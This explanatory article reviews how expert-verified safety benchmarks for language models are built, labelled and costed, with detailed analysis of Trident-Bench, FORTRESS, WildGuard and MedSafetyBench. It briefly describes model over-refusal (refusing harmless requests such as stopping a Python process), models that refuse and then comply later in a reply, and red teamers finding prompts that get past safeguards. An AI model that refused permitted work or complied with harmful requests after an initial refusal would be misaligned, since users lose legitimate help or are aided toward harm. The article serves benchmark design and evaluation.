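# Expert-verified safety benchmarks for large language models: cost, scale and the limits of hand validation

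## What an expert-verified safety benchmark is

A safety benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to measure how often a model behaves harmfully. Many of the inputs are harmful prompts, which are requests that a model should not fulfil under the benchmark's rules. If a model refuses 950 out of 1,000 of them, its failure rate is 5%, but that figure depends on all 1,000 requests having been correctly judged harmful. A benchmark is expert-verified if people trained in the relevant domain accepted every item. Automatically labelled benchmarks instead use one or more models to assign the labels, without a person checking each item, which is how some datasets reach tens of thousands of entries.

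A safety benchmark requires a judgement about what counts as harm, as well as answers that can be checked like those of an arithmetic test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and called them normative for this reason. A newer model may know more than its predecessor and still score worse, because it can now help with things the older one could not. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and fails, so a wrongly labelled item counts as much as a correctly labelled one.

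### A short history

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues identified 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. The earliest tested for gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Nine datasets appeared before 2021, 16 in 2021 and 17 in 2022. After ChatGPT's release, the yearly count rose to 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024.

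The datasets range in size from 40 prompts, written by the researchers who published them, to 21.5 million multiple-choice questions, which a program assembled from survey answers. People wrote the entries by hand in 70 of the 144 datasets, and the writers were mostly the researchers who published the dataset. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of text that language models generated. The number that took some or all of their material from older datasets rose from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024, so an old labelling mistake can turn up again in a new benchmark. Röttger and colleagues chose not to judge quality, and their counts don't show how many of these datasets anyone with domain training checked.

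*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. The annual count peaked at 57 in 2023, fell 18% in 2024 and fell more steeply in 2025. Solanke interprets this as a shift from expansion to consolidation in the field. But the earlier list by Röttger and colleagues shows a rise in 2024, and the two lists use different inclusion criteria, so the slowdown may be partly due to which benchmarks were counted.

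### One item from draft to grade

In an invented example of a benchmark item, an investment adviser tells a chatbot that a fund pays her for each client she refers, then asks for a letter recommending the fund that hides the payment. A researcher might write this request, or a language model might generate it when instructed to produce requests that break a particular rule. The rule here is real. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, requires its members to disclose anything that could impair their independence.

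A reviewer compares the request with the rule and marks it harmful. This verdict is the prompt label, and the builders settle it before they test any model. They then attach a safe response, a reference reply that refuses, redirects or explains without helping the harmful aim. Here it might decline to hide the payment and offer a letter that discloses it. The safe response also needs checking. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, told their reviewers to count a reply as unsafe if it refuses but gets the professional rule wrong.

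The item is then given to the model being tested. Suppose the model replies that concealment would be improper, but adds that most advisers put such payments in small print on the last page, where few clients look. The response grade is the decision about whether that reply was safe, and it has to be made again for every model and every run. Early benchmarks searched replies for words such as "sorry". *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method fails when a model refuses at first and complies a paragraph later. Many recent benchmarks instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies or labels items according to written instructions.

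A guard model is a classifier that flags harmful prompts or replies, and developers often run one alongside a chatbot to block them. Test sets for guard models contain both prompts and replies, all labelled in advance. Evaluators can therefore score a guard model by comparing its outputs with those labels, without a judge.

### Why the prompt label and the response grade come apart

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, asked the people who labelled their test set three separate questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. Labellers had to judge the request and the reply independently of each other. This matters because every combination of answers occurs. If a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program, and the model refuses with a remark about violence, the request and the reply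 are both harmless, but the model has still failed. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. A harmless request can also get a harmful reply. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, a 2026 study of 1,250 prompt-and-reply pairs, rates the severity of the prompt and the reply separately and measures the share of harmful replies that followed a safe prompt.

A set made up solely of harmful prompts can mislead, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Knight and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart to every harmful prompt in their benchmark, FORTRESS, to catch over-refusal.

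Experts can check a benchmark's contents or grade the tested models' answers, and a benchmark that uses experts for one may leave the other to machines. In Hui and colleagues' Trident-Bench dataset, reviewers with domain training approved the prompts and the safe responses, while two LLM judges grade the tested models' answers. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes earlier work in which psychiatrists instead graded the answers as safe, borderline or unsafe. That study used 16 prompts, few enough for doctors to read everything.

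In a compromise between these arrangements, experts write the marking scheme and a model applies it. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, has a separate scheme for each of its 450 questions. An expert researcher wrote each scheme, then went through it with a second expert in the topic, and they often changed it extensively. A model then used the scheme to score replies. How closely the scores reflect the experts' judgment therefore depends on how well the model follows the scheme.

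### Why domain training might matter

Almost anyone would see what is wrong with the adviser's letter, but other harmful requests are harder to recognize. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the value that a lender or regulator gives an asset, to allow for its risk. Hiding a large one makes a risky holding look safe. A reader who doesn't know the term would think the request was about grooming or routine accounting, and would judge it harmless.

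A non-expert can also mistake a harmless question for a harmful one. A question about how to strip a bond might sound like a plan to damage something, but it is about separating a bond's interest payments from its principal. General instructions help little with either mistake. Rao and colleagues gave their annotators a list of harm categories and asked them to use common sense for anything outside it, which is reasonable for insults and scams but less so for a breach of a professional code.

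The case for using experts in finance, medicine and law is plausible, but Choi and colleagues argue it from examples, which show that a generalist could miss a harm but not how often this happens. The haircut problem is also about vocabulary, and a language model may well know more financial vocabulary than a generalist annotator, so the weakness of untrained people doesn't show that only experts can do the work.

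### What "expert" can mean

The word "expert" covers very different credentials. The psychiatrists who graded replies are licensed professionals. Choi and colleagues had their finance items checked by co-authors with jobs in the financial sector. Hui and colleagues required a bachelor's degree and relevant coursework, but no professional licence. The three "experts" in *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) are better described as trained generalists, because they qualified through experience in evaluating model safety, devising categories of harm or annotating model output.

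Rao and colleagues do not claim that their annotators have domain expertise. They recruited workers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept those who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. *Omni-UBench* (2026) calls four language models "expert annotators". Readers therefore learn very little from the description "expert-annotated" unless they also know the annotators' credentials.

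Licensed specialists can also disagree about what counts as harm. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful in their own field, and that getting them to a satisfactory level took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation. Another developer thought that such disagreement reflects real differences between communities, and that a benchmark should represent those differences rather than remove them through training. Five interviews are a weak basis for generalising, but if the second developer is right, a high agreement figure may partly measure how thoroughly the builders coached their reviewers.

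### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same label. It flatters them when one label dominates, because two people who mark nearly everything harmful will agree most of the time without reading carefully. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

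$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share that would arise if each reviewer handed out labels at random while keeping to his or her own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 candidate prompts:

| | Reviewer B: harmful | Reviewer B: harmless |
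|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A: harmful** | 80 | 5 |
| **Reviewer A: harmless** | 5 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 items, so $p_o = 0.90$. Each calls 85% of the prompts harmful. By chance, they would both say "harmful" on 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the items and both say "harmless" on 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so $p_e = 0.745$. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If the pool were evenly balanced, with the same ten disagreements but 45 items that both call harmful and 45 that both call harmless, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

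Builders of safety benchmarks often start from a pool of candidates written to be harmful. Two projects with equally careful reviewers can report quite different kappas because their pools differ. Some builders also keep an item only if every reviewer accepts it. Every reviewer has then labelled every remaining item "harmful", so $p_o$ and $p_e$ both equal 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero. An informative kappa therefore has to be calculated on the candidates before filtering.

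Kappa also does not measure correctness, since two reviewers who misread "haircut" in the same way agree perfectly. One developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". The same caution applies when the raters are a person and a model, or two models.

### How much of a dataset people check

In stricter benchmarks, several trained reviewers read every item. In Trident-Bench, for example, three reviewers must all accept an item. In FORTRESS, one independent expert reviewed each harmful prompt. A single reviewer can catch obvious errors, but one verdict per item can't show which items a second expert would have disputed.

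Checking a sample costs far less than checking every item and serves a different purpose. Rao and colleagues had people label 500 items to audit the machine labels in WildGuardMix, whose training set has 86,759 items. An audit like this can estimate how often the labels are wrong, but it doesn't correct the errors in the unread items. Choi and colleagues checked one domain of their ExpGuardMix test set, finance, and treated the result as a reason for confidence in the medical and legal items that no expert had read.

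Builders can also send only the doubtful items to human experts. In *TRACE* (2026), three models label each item and must support their labels with a passage from the text. If no model in the majority quotes a passage that actually occurs in the text, the item goes to the experts. This reserves the experts' limited time for items the models visibly struggle with. However, all three models could misread the same technical term and quote the sentence accurately, and no person would ever see the item. The relabelling for *Omni-UBench* had no human check, so every mistake of that kind stays in the benchmark.

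The table lists four datasets, with one split into two parts because parts of the same dataset can receive very different amounts of checking. Red teamers are people who probe models for unsafe behaviour.

| Dataset | Built by | Size | Who labelled the items | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trident-Bench | Hui and colleagues | 2,635 harmful prompts, each with a safe response | Graduates with coursework in finance, medicine or law | Every prompt and every safe response, three reviewers each |
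| FORTRESS | Knight and colleagues | 1,010 harmful prompts, 500 of them public | Experienced red teamers, who wrote the prompts | Every harmful prompt, one independent expert each |
| ExpGuardMix, test set | Choi and colleagues | 2,275 items | Three language models | The 964 finance items, by co-authors working in the financial sector |
| WildGuardMix, test set | Rao and colleagues | 1,725 prompt-and-reply pairs | Screened crowdworkers, three per pair | Every pair, with a second look where GPT-4 disagreed |
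| WildGuardMix, training set | Rao and colleagues | 86,759 items | Mostly models | An audit sample of 500 |

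## The record of one benchmark: how Trident-Bench was built and what it cost

Trident-Bench is a good case study because Hui and colleagues described where their candidate prompts came from, how they selected and instructed their reviewers, and what they paid in total. These details are enough to work out how many prompts each stage removed and roughly what each stage cost.

### Three codes of conduct as the definition of harm

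Hui and colleagues took their definition of harm from three professional codes. They used the CFA Institute's standards for finance, the American Medical Association's Principles of Medical Ethics for medicine, and, for law, the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which American states use as a template for their own rules. A request counts as harmful if it asks for help breaking a rule in any of these codes, even if breaking it would be legal.

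Borrowing a profession's code lets reviewers who disagree about a request look up the rule. But it also limits "harm" to what the profession has written down. One CFA standard governs how people may refer to the CFA qualification, so a request for help with overstating one's credentials counts for as much as a request about market manipulation. The law list includes the ABA's rule on free legal work, which the rule's title describes as voluntary, and it is hard to see what a harmful request under it would be. Yet the list omits Rules 3.3 and 3.4, which cover honesty towards the court and fairness to the opposing side, even though lying to a judge is one of the first things a layperson would expect a test of legal ethics to include.

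The codes also differ in how finely they divide a profession's duties. The finance list has 22 standards, the law list 53 rules and the medical list nine principles. Each domain started with 1,000 candidates, an average of about 45 per finance standard, 19 per law rule and 111 per medical principle. One medical principle is the duty to continue one's education. It would be difficult to write a hundred requests that breach it in different ways, so the medical part may contain more near-duplicates than the law part.

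*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a later project based on professional codes, took a stricter view of which rules are usable. It built requests from fifteen Russian-language codes and included a clause only if the text of an answer could itself violate it. One reader checked 745 clauses by hand and found that 155, about one in five, met this condition. Many of the others contained no duty at all. These clauses are smaller units than the rules in Trident-Bench, so the proportion can't be applied there, but the distinction between rules that an answer can itself violate and rules that it can't is still relevant. For example, a duty to retain records is breached when somebody destroys them, and a chatbot's reply can only contribute to that indirectly.

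### From a rule to 1,000 candidates

Language models wrote all the candidate requests. In each domain, GPT-4o produced 750, and fine-tuned versions of two smaller open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mixtral 7B, produced the other 250. The generating model received the full text of one rule at a time and returned 15 requests that would breach it, so every candidate was linked to a rule before any reviewer saw it. Each request is under 50 words, and Hui and colleagues asked for an equal mix of direct instructions and leading questions.

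A single round of 15 requests for each of the 53 law rules comes to 795, but the tally for law includes only 750 from GPT-4o. The team may have skipped some rules or discarded some requests before it started counting. If it discarded requests, the share of first drafts that reached the final benchmark is lower than the published totals suggest.

Hui and colleagues chose their main source of prompts after a small trial in the legal domain. Ten of the law reviewers ranked requests that eight combinations of model and method had produced for the same rule, from most to least realistic and harmful. Combinations using GPT-4o came first, second, fifth and seventh. This ranking is decent support for choosing the winning combination, but weaker support for Hui and colleagues' broader conclusion that GPT-4o's requests seemed significantly more natural than those from the fine-tuned models.

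The trial also let the reviewers help choose the source of the prompts they would later judge. This sensibly avoided paying people to reject bad drafts, but it probably also raised the share of prompts that passed. A team that takes candidates from an untested source can expect to lose more of them.

### Six votes on every pair

Reviewers of harmful prompts had to treat each one as a real message to an AI assistant and decide whether the writer wanted information or help with misconduct. For example, asking what insider trading is would be harmless, but asking how to do it unnoticed would be harmful. If a prompt was harmful, the reviewer chose the rule or rules it clearly violated, with the full text on screen, and added a comment if the case was borderline. A checklist included whether a professional who did what the prompt requested would face a fine, disciplinary action or the loss of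 a licence.

Each harmful prompt also received one safe response. A classifier screened the response, a person checked it, and three reviewers then voted on it. The reviewers had to reject any response that hinted at how to carry out the harmful request or misstated the rule it gave as grounds for refusing.

Under this unanimity rule, three people had to accept the prompt and three had to accept the response, so a single objection among the six votes removed the pair.

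| Domain | Rules listed | Candidates | Pairs kept | Retention rate | Pairs kept per rule, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 22 | 1,000 | 911 | 91.1% | 41 |
| Law | 53 | 1,000 | 887 | 88.7% | 17 |
| Medicine | 9 | 1,000 | 837 | 83.7% | 93 |
| All | 84 | 3,000 | 2,635 | 87.8% | 31 |

The total number of prompts is slightly uncertain. An appendix gives 2,652, which Anichkov and colleagues also use, but the three domain counts add up to 2,635, so that is the safer figure. Using the larger total would raise the retention rate by only about half a percentage point.

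### What a retention rate of 88% implies

The calculations in this part and the next are worked from the published totals and are not Hui and colleagues' own. Suppose that each of the six votes is independent and that each reviewer accepts an item with the same probability $p$. The chance that a pair survives is then

$$P(\text{kept}) = p^6$$

Setting this equal to 0.878 gives $p \approx 0.98$, so each reviewer would have rejected only about one item in fifty. The formula is very sensitive to $p$, as the next table shows for 3,000 candidates and a fixed budget of 18,000 dollars.

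| Chance that one reviewer accepts | Share of pairs kept | Pairs kept | Cost per kept pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 89% | 2,657 | $6.77 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 2,205 | $8.16 |
| 0.90 | 53% | 1,594 | $11.29 |
| 0.80 | 26% | 786 | $22.89 |

If six reviewers each independently accept nine items in ten, a rule requiring unanimous approval would reject almost half the candidates. Trident-Bench kept most of its items because its reviewers rarely objected. The same procedure could produce a benchmark half the size if the material were more contentious or the reviewers stricter.

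Independence is a strong assumption, however, because reviewers who read the same bad prompt will tend to reject it together. If the three reviewers at each stage always voted alike, each stage would amount to a single vote, and $p$ would be about 0.94. If all six always voted alike, $p$ would be 0.88. The same retention rate is consistent with each of these cases, so telling them apart would require the individual votes.

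The same uncertainty affects how many pairs the unanimity rule discarded that a majority rule would have kept. If the reviewers voted independently, requiring two out of three votes for both the prompt and the response would have kept about 2,992 pairs, including about 357 of the 365 that were discarded. If they always voted together, it would have kept none of the discarded pairs. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, and some of the discarded pairs were probably cases that two trained reviewers considered clearly harmful and a third did not. Dropping them makes the remaining labels cleaner but removes disputed cases from the test.

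Still, there is a good argument for the rule. If each reviewer would wrongly accept a faulty prompt 30% of the time, a majority of three would accept it about 22% of the time, but all three would accept it only 2.7% of the time. The benefit shrinks if reviewers make the same mistakes, which is likely when they have taken similar courses and read the same guidelines.

A high acceptance rate also makes inattention hard to detect. If careful reviewers accept 98% of items, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it will match them on 98% of votes. The candidates came from models that had been told to write harmful requests, so "accept" was nearly always the right answer, and a tired reviewer would have learned this quickly. Mixing in some plainly harmless requests would have exposed reviewers who had stopped reading.

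Reviewers rejected almost twice as many candidates in medicine (163) as in finance (89). If votes were independent, the rejection rate per vote was about 2.9% in medicine and 1.5% in finance. The nine broad principles may have produced vaguer requests, medical ethics may depend more on circumstances that a 50-word prompt leaves out, or the medical reviewers may have been stricter. The totals fit any of these explanations.

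### What 18,000 dollars bought

The annotation cost over 18,000 US dollars, or about 7 dollars for each pair in the finished benchmark. Hui and colleagues call the work very costly. If all 3,000 candidates received six votes, there were 18,000 votes at about 1 dollar each. Ending the vote on a candidate at the first objection would have saved very little, because there were so few objections that the average candidate would still have needed 5.7 votes.

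If the review is treated as a search for bad items, the team paid about 49 dollars for each of the 365 pairs it removed, though nobody knows how many of those were bad. A lighter review, with one vote on each prompt and one on each response, would have cost about 6,000 dollars at the same price per vote. If the votes were independent, it would have removed about 127 pairs. The other four votes on each pair made up two-thirds of the cost and, on the same assumption, led to the remaining 238 removals.

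Half of the votes were on the safe responses. These are useful for training a model to refuse well, but the scoring that Hui and colleagues describe does not use them. In that scoring, LLM judges rate each tested model's reply on a scale of willingness to help. A team that only wanted a test could have bought the prompt votes alone for about 9,000 dollars and kept more prompts. On the independence assumption, about 2,812 prompts would have passed the three prompt votes, and the response votes then removed about 177 of them.

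A dollar per vote also limits who can do the reviewing. It pays for three minutes of work at 20 dollars an hour, which seems enough for a short prompt and a checklist, but only 18 seconds at 200 dollars an hour. If a careful vote takes three minutes, 18,000 votes take 900 hours, which would have cost 180,000 dollars at the higher rate. These hourly rates are only illustrations, but they show how much the price depended on not requiring professional licences.

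### How expert the experts were

Reviewers needed a bachelor's degree and relevant coursework, such as a course in financial or biomedical ethics, but no professional licence. Hui and colleagues say they set these requirements to get reviewers who could reason about ethics in the domain while keeping the work scalable. The low cost therefore doesn't show that professional judgement is cheap, because the team chose people who don't charge professional fees.

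The same minimum qualification means different things in the three domains. A finance graduate has roughly the same education as many people entering the profession. In the United States, where all three codes come from, law and medicine are graduate subjects, so someone with a bachelor's degree and a course in biomedical ethics may never have attended medical school. If the reviewers only just met the requirement, the medical reviewers had the least professional training, though some may have been far better qualified.

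Reviewers also had to score at least 90% on a quiz of 20 multiple-choice questions. Hui and colleagues modelled the questions on a licensing exam for American doctors, the ethics exam that most American states require of new lawyers, and the ethics parts of the first two CFA levels. Anyone who failed could study extra material and try again.

The quiz screens out weak candidates, but 20 questions are too few to separate good candidates from fairly good ones. Someone who answers 80% of such questions correctly on average has about a one-in-five chance of getting the 18 right answers needed to pass. A second attempt with new questions raises the chance of passing to 37%, and repeating the same questions would raise it further. The format also tests recall of rules more than judgement about unclear cases.

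This level of training was probably enough for many of the prompts. Reviewers had the text of each rule in front of them, and the benchmark focuses on explicitly harmful prompts, which Hui and colleagues list as a limitation. A reviewer without a law degree can see what is wrong with secretly passing a client's information to the press. Choi and colleagues justify the use of experts with a different kind of example, in which technical vocabulary hides the harm. Explicit requests give experts less opportunity to notice what others would miss.

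Some items call for professional experience. The checklist question about fines and lost licences depends on how disciplinary bodies act in practice, which people mostly learn on the job. In one published example, a user asks about withholding a negative test result from a patient. The tested model replies that a delay can be acceptable in certain cases, such as when the patient is emotionally unstable. Hui and colleagues present this reply as unsafe, and they may well be right. But a practising doctor would be better placed than a graduate who has taken an ethics course to say when, if ever, a short delay is defensible, and a vote among three people with similar training can't make up for that lack of experience.

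Trident-Bench is therefore "expert-verified" only in a modest sense. The term here means six acceptances from people who had academic training in the subject and had passed a short ethics quiz, which is a stronger check than common sense but weaker than professional review.

### Do the prompts resemble real requests?

Hui and colleagues tested the realism of their prompts by comparing them with public questions from professional exams. They drew 30 examples at random after every 1,000, for a total of 90 over three rounds. Reviewers rated more than 90% of the sampled prompts as comparable to the exam questions in fidelity and difficulty.

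Exam questions are a strange comparison for this purpose. They are written to teach or test a rule, and working advisers don't usually phrase their messages that way. A model that has read many practice exams will also produce similar questions easily. An exam question about whether an adviser may leave out poor results is harmless, and a model should answer it. A prompt's close resemblance to an exam question is therefore some reason to doubt that the prompt is harmful, especially if it is a leading question, because a nervous trainee and a dishonest adviser could both ask whether something is allowed.

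Anichkov and colleagues asked specialists more directly whether a request was plausible for the profession concerned. The specialists rated 99.5% of 1,200 annotated elements as fully plausible. These elements cover 279 distinct requests, because the specialists saw the same request alongside answers from several models. This result suggests that models can write believable professional requests without a person approving each one. The ratings don't measure whether each request is correctly labelled as harmful or harmless.

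### Checking the judges on 125 replies

Once the prompts were fixed, two LLM judges, Claude 3.5 and Gemma 2-9B, each scored every reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the final score was the average. The accompanying reference is to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is not quite certain which version did the grading. The average can hide disagreement, since a 3 may mean that both judges saw partial compliance or that one saw a clear refusal and the other full compliance.

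Hui and colleagues compared the judges' grades with human grades on 125 replies, 25 from each of five models, all to finance prompts. The comparison left out law and medicine, and a judge that recognizes evasive financial advice may still miss a problem in a legal or medical answer. Twenty-five replies per model are also very few for detecting whether a judge is lenient towards one model in particular.

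The grading scale also omits part of the reviewers' standard, which required them to reject a safe response that refused the request but misstated the rule. The judges' scale measures willingness to help, so a firm refusal with a wrong explanation can still get the best score. In one published example of a safe reply, a model declines to help present only a fund's profitable years, partly on the ground that this violates "fair dealing". In the CFA standards, fair dealing concerns the equal treatment of clients, and a separate standard covers presenting performance. A strict reviewer might have rejected this reply as a reference response, but it counts as a success when a tested model gives it.

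Anichkov and colleagues instead had specialists check the judge, while a program accepted the requests without a person reading each one. Three specialists labelled 1,860 elements, and a fourth person settled the unresolved cases. The team finalized the judge's instructions before collecting any of these labels. On the three questions the judge had to answer, its agreement with the final human labels was between 0.89 and 0.93, measured by Gwet's AC1. This statistic corrects for chance, like Cohen's kappa, but is more stable when one label dominates.

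The specialists found the task harder than these figures suggest. All three agreed on whether an answer breached the clause for only 75% of the elements. Trident-Bench's reviewers accepted nearly everything they saw, but they had a different job. A prompt written to break a known rule is much easier to judge than a tested model's reply, which suggests that Hui and colleagues put most of their human effort into the easier judgement. They collected up to 18,000 votes on prompts and safe responses, but had people look at only 125 of the replies that determine a model's score.

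Later users may not keep even this safeguard. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the law and finance prompts with GPT-4o as the only judge, so the comparison on 125 replies does not cover the paper's grades.

### False refusals far from the boundary

Trident-Bench contains only harmful prompts, so Hui and colleagues measured false refusals on other datasets of exam-style and question-answering items. These datasets can detect a model that has stopped answering ordinary questions about finance, law or medicine. They are much less likely to detect one that refuses whenever a question mentions conflicts of interest or patient records, because few ordinary exam questions involve topics that close to misconduct.

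Anichkov and colleagues tested the boundary between harmful and harmless requests by pairing every harmful request with a harmless twin that has the same setting and people but a legitimate aim. In their main comparison, no model refused more than 8 of 279 twins, and the most cautious model refused 187 of the harmful versions and only 7 of the twins. This is mildly reassuring about Trident-Bench because it suggests that recent models can refuse misconduct without refusing everything that resembles it. It doesn't show whether the older and more specialized models that Hui and colleagues tested can do the same.

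When specialists labelled answers to a sample of the harmless twins, they found that about 14% of the answers still breached the clause, so some of these requests seem to elicit the content they were supposed to avoid. People would need to check the harmless twins too, which would add to the cost.

Hui and colleagues already had some material for an over-refusal test. In each domain, their reviewer guidelines set a harmful prompt beside a harmless one on the same rule, such as a question about giving favoured clients an early look at research next to one about the best way to distribute research to clients. If reviewers rejected any of the 365 discarded pairs because they thought the prompt was harmless, those prompts could also have formed the start of the test, with no extra writing costs.

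## Size, losses and cost in other expert-checked safety benchmarks

Hui and colleagues published both the number of candidates for Trident-Bench and the number that survived, which gives a retention rate of 88%. Builders of other expert-checked benchmarks often publish only the final size. Many also let reviewers correct a faulty item instead of discarding it, so a high retention rate for their benchmarks would not mean that the first drafts were good.

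### Correcting items instead of discarding them

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models know how to work safely in a laboratory. It measures knowledge rather than refusal, because its questions don't ask for help with misconduct. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, and the team also turned 404 laboratory scenarios into 3,128 open-ended questions about hazards and their consequences.

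The experts were PhD students and postdoctoral researchers at the University of Notre Dame with at least three years of laboratory experience. They picked out the key points in safety manuals from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and GPT-4o drafted questions from those points. At least two experts then read each draft independently, editing the wording and leaving comments for each other. They settled disagreements by discussing the question and rechecking the manual.

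Trident-Bench removed an item after one objection, whereas in LabSafety Bench an objection led to a discussion, which saves questions that one reader has misunderstood. Discussion works well when a manual contains the answer, but it would work less well for deciding whether a request is harmful, because the rule may not settle the case. The more confident reader may also win the discussion, and the finished dataset won't record the disagreement.

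Zhou and colleagues do not report how many drafts the review discarded. They instructed GPT-4o to invent four risky decisions for each scenario, which would make 1,616 questions about consequences, but the benchmark has 1,512. The other 104, or 6%, may have failed the review, or GPT-4o may sometimes have returned fewer than four decisions.

A panel of five people did most of the checking. If two of them read each of the 3,893 questions, each person read more than 1,500, which would take about 52 hours at two minutes per question. With so few readers, one person's blind spot could affect a large part of the benchmark.

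Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, addressed this problem by having at least two experts from different organisations check every question. Reviewers from separate organisations are less likely to make the same mistake. Like LabSafety Bench, WMDP tests a model's knowledge. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, written by academics and technical consultants, cover knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The team removed sensitive and export-controlled material so that the benchmark would not help an attacker. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the questions closest to the real danger are missing.

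Benchmark builders can also get expert judgement by reusing work that professionals have already done. *SAFARI* (2026), a test of hazard analysis for cars, starts from analyses that certified safety engineers produced for industrial projects. Two engineers reviewed each sample, and a senior engineer resolved the remaining disagreements. Builders of refusal benchmarks can rarely reuse existing work, because professionals don't normally produce collections of harmful requests.

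### How much of MedSafetyBench doctors checked

*MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,800 harmful medical requests based on the same nine American Medical Association principles that Hui and colleagues later used. GPT-4 wrote half of the requests and Llama 2 wrote the other half. The research team inspected them and edited the inadequate ones. Then 25 doctors each judged 25 randomly selected requests and said which of the principles, if any, each request violated. No doctor checked the safe responses.

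Some doctors will have seen the same requests. With random selection, the expected number of different requests that at least one doctor saw is

$$1800 \times \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{25}{1800}\right)^{25}\right] \approx 531$$

Doctors never saw about 70% of the benchmark, so the study audited only a sample. The extent of checking is less clear in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a test of high-risk medical queries. The paper limits the role of human experts to "curation and safety validation", which could mean that they read every item or only spot-checked some.

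The doctors found a violation in 567 of their 625 judgements, or 91%. The other 9% are not necessarily labelling errors. Han and colleagues report that another doctor had judged 18 of the 58 remaining requests unethical, and they call these requests grey areas. The evidence for this is stronger than 18 out of 58 suggests, because each request had only about a 28% chance of reaching a second doctor, so only about 17 of the 58 would have had a second reader. It seems that when one doctor saw nothing wrong with a request and another doctor also read it, the second almost always found a violation.

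This pattern suggests that the objections were scattered across the requests rather than concentrated on a few bad ones. If so, a unanimity rule would have discarded many usable requests. Three doctors who each independently accept 91% of requests would all accept only about 75%, so the rule would discard roughly 450 of the 1,800 requests, even though most doctors would consider most of those harmful. The numbers are small, but they give some support to the assumption that votes are independent, which could not be tested with the published totals for Trident-Bench.

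The doctors also objected more often than Trident-Bench's medical reviewers, whose implied rejection rate was about 3% per vote. The two groups reviewed different requests, so this doesn't prove that doctors are stricter than graduates. The doctors may also have rushed, since Han and colleagues expected the survey to take at most 15 minutes, or 36 seconds per request, including the choice among nine principles.

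The benchmark still has 1,800 requests after the survey, which showed that they cover the principles unevenly. The doctors matched fewer requests to the principle on continued study than to the principles on competence or honesty, which fits the earlier suspicion about that principle.

### Losing the items that machines grade badly

The prompts in FORTRESS come from a small group of red teamers at Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data. Between 24 March and 18 April 2025, they tried out requests on models from several developers until they found ones that got past the safeguards. Knight and colleagues also had them write four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, to be used in marking the model's reply.

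Most of the losses in this process probably happened before anyone submitted a prompt. Knight and colleagues point out that finding a single weakness by hand can take hours, but they don't report how many attempts failed or how many prompts the independent reviewers rejected.

To test the marking schemes, red teamers and three LLM judges answered the schemes' questions about sample replies. The team rewrote ambiguous questions, measured the agreement again and discarded the 60 schemes on which people and models agreed least. The size of the pool before this cut is unknown. If the 60 were in addition to the final 1,010 prompts, the loss was about 6%. If they were in addition to the 500 public prompts alone, it was about 11%.

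The cut also made the benchmark favour prompts whose replies a machine can grade. A scheme may have had low agreement because it was badly worded or because the reply contained a subtle harm that the judges missed, but the cut removed it in either case. The published agreement between the judges and people, 89% on the public set, covers only the schemes that were kept, so agreement on the original pool must have been lower.

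The red teamers' expertise was mainly in testing models. Their degrees included classical philology, anthropology, journalism and criminal justice, although the group also had a medical doctor and people with experience in cybersecurity and explosives. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators lack the deep domain knowledge of real malicious actors. These backgrounds are quite suitable for finding requests that a model should have refused, but less so for judging whether a technical answer would help someone cause harm, which many of the grading questions require.

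### When the hardest labels come last

A benchmark can also be short of usable items because its labelling is unfinished. *Beyond English and Evasion* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao, 2026) introduced ChiSafe-PAS, a set of 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm and violence, illegal trade, fraud and political satire. The labels record whether a model should refuse, redirect the user or answer normally. Only 1,544 prompts have complete labels. The other 353 are all in the self-harm and violence domain, where just 147 of 500 prompts are fully labelled.

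A retention rate of 81% would wrongly count the unlabelled prompts as rejected. They still need to be labelled, and they belong to the domain where Zaghouani and colleagues consider the stakes highest. The labelled part currently has 501 prompts about illegal trade and 147 about self-harm and violence, so an overall average would mostly reflect the easier domains.

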